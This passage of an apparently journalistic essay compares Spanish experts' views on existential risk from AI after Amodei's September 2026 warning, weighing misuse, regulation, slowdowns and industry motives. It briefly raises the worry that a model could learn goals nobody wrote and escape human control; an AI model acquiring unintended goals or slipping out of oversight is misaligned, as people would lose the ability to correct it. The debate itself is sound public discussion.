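Luis's advice about how to communicate seems sound. A viewer who has caught a chatbot inventing a book title learns more from that than from an imaginary machine. People who warn of existential risk can also start with current systems. A listener who understands how a model learns from examples is close to understanding the worry that it could learn goals nobody wrote.

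By September 2026, Amodei's warning was on the laSexta website, where anyone might read it and wonder whether to believe it. An expert who answered only that films aren't real would have told the reader nothing about Amodei's reasons. The phrase "science fiction" makes this mistake easier because it can mean a film plot or any forecast about machines that don't exist yet, and a forecast, unlike a plot, should be answered with an argument. An account of present AI is therefore better if it includes how fast the systems are changing and admits that experts disagree about later ones, and Luis's "for now" leaves room for both.

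### Where other Spanish experts stand

Spanish specialists already disagreed widely in 2023. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI in Granada, told Terrasa that worrying about superintelligence at that point was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ulises Cortés, of the national supercomputing centre in Barcelona, signed the pause letter, though the reasons he gave Terrasa had more to do with falsehoods and lax laws than with runaway machines. Like Luis, who compared AI to cars to suggest that protections improve as people drive, Cortés used the comparison to talk about safety. He complained that there were hardly any protections, as if someone had left a thousand uncertified cars around Madrid for anybody to drive, with or without a licence.

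Torres clearly stated the priorities view when he told Rada that he wasn't dismissing the distant problems, only putting more imminent ones first, because people could already do terrible things with current technology. He opposed both a slowdown and giving AI "absolute autonomy". He said he saw no problem as long as AI stayed under our control, but whether it will is the point in dispute.

After Amodei's call, a new round of experts addressed the question. Cristian Canton, a former AI manager at Meta who now directs AI research at the supercomputing centre, told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that AI is "not going to kill us all" and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. Amparo Alonso, a professor in A Coruña, pointed out in El Español's *¿Es realmente peligrosa la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) that this was not the first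 alarm. She still wanted society to decide "as soon as possible" what kind of AI it wants, rather than leave the matter to technology companies, an argument for acting early that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction.

Others distrust the people making the argument. In Letras Libres in January, Diéguez (2026) described existential risk as a favourite story of technology magnates who reject regulation, in which only they can build a safe superintelligence and so everyone must leave them free to do it. The September calls don't fit this description well, since the magnates were now asking to go slower. But a slowdown can also suit the companies that design it, and del Castillo (2026) reports in *¿Se puede 'frenar' la IA?* that China and various experts were asking who should set the pace. Torres had been suspicious of Elon Musk for signing the 2023 letter while trying to buy thousands of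 AI chips. Such suspicions are a reason to want outside evidence, as with Luis's claims about AI's usefulness, but they don't show that any step of the argument is false.

Jon Hernández, with his warning of November 2026, differs most from Luis in tone. He told Hadad that the alarm had only recently gone viral, and that he was already reporting scientists' fears about the speed of development when he started his YouTube channel in 2023. He and Luis both advise companies on adopting new technology, so people can do that work without being reassuring. Calm may attract clients, but alarm may also attract viewers, and Hernández has more than 800,000 subscribers.
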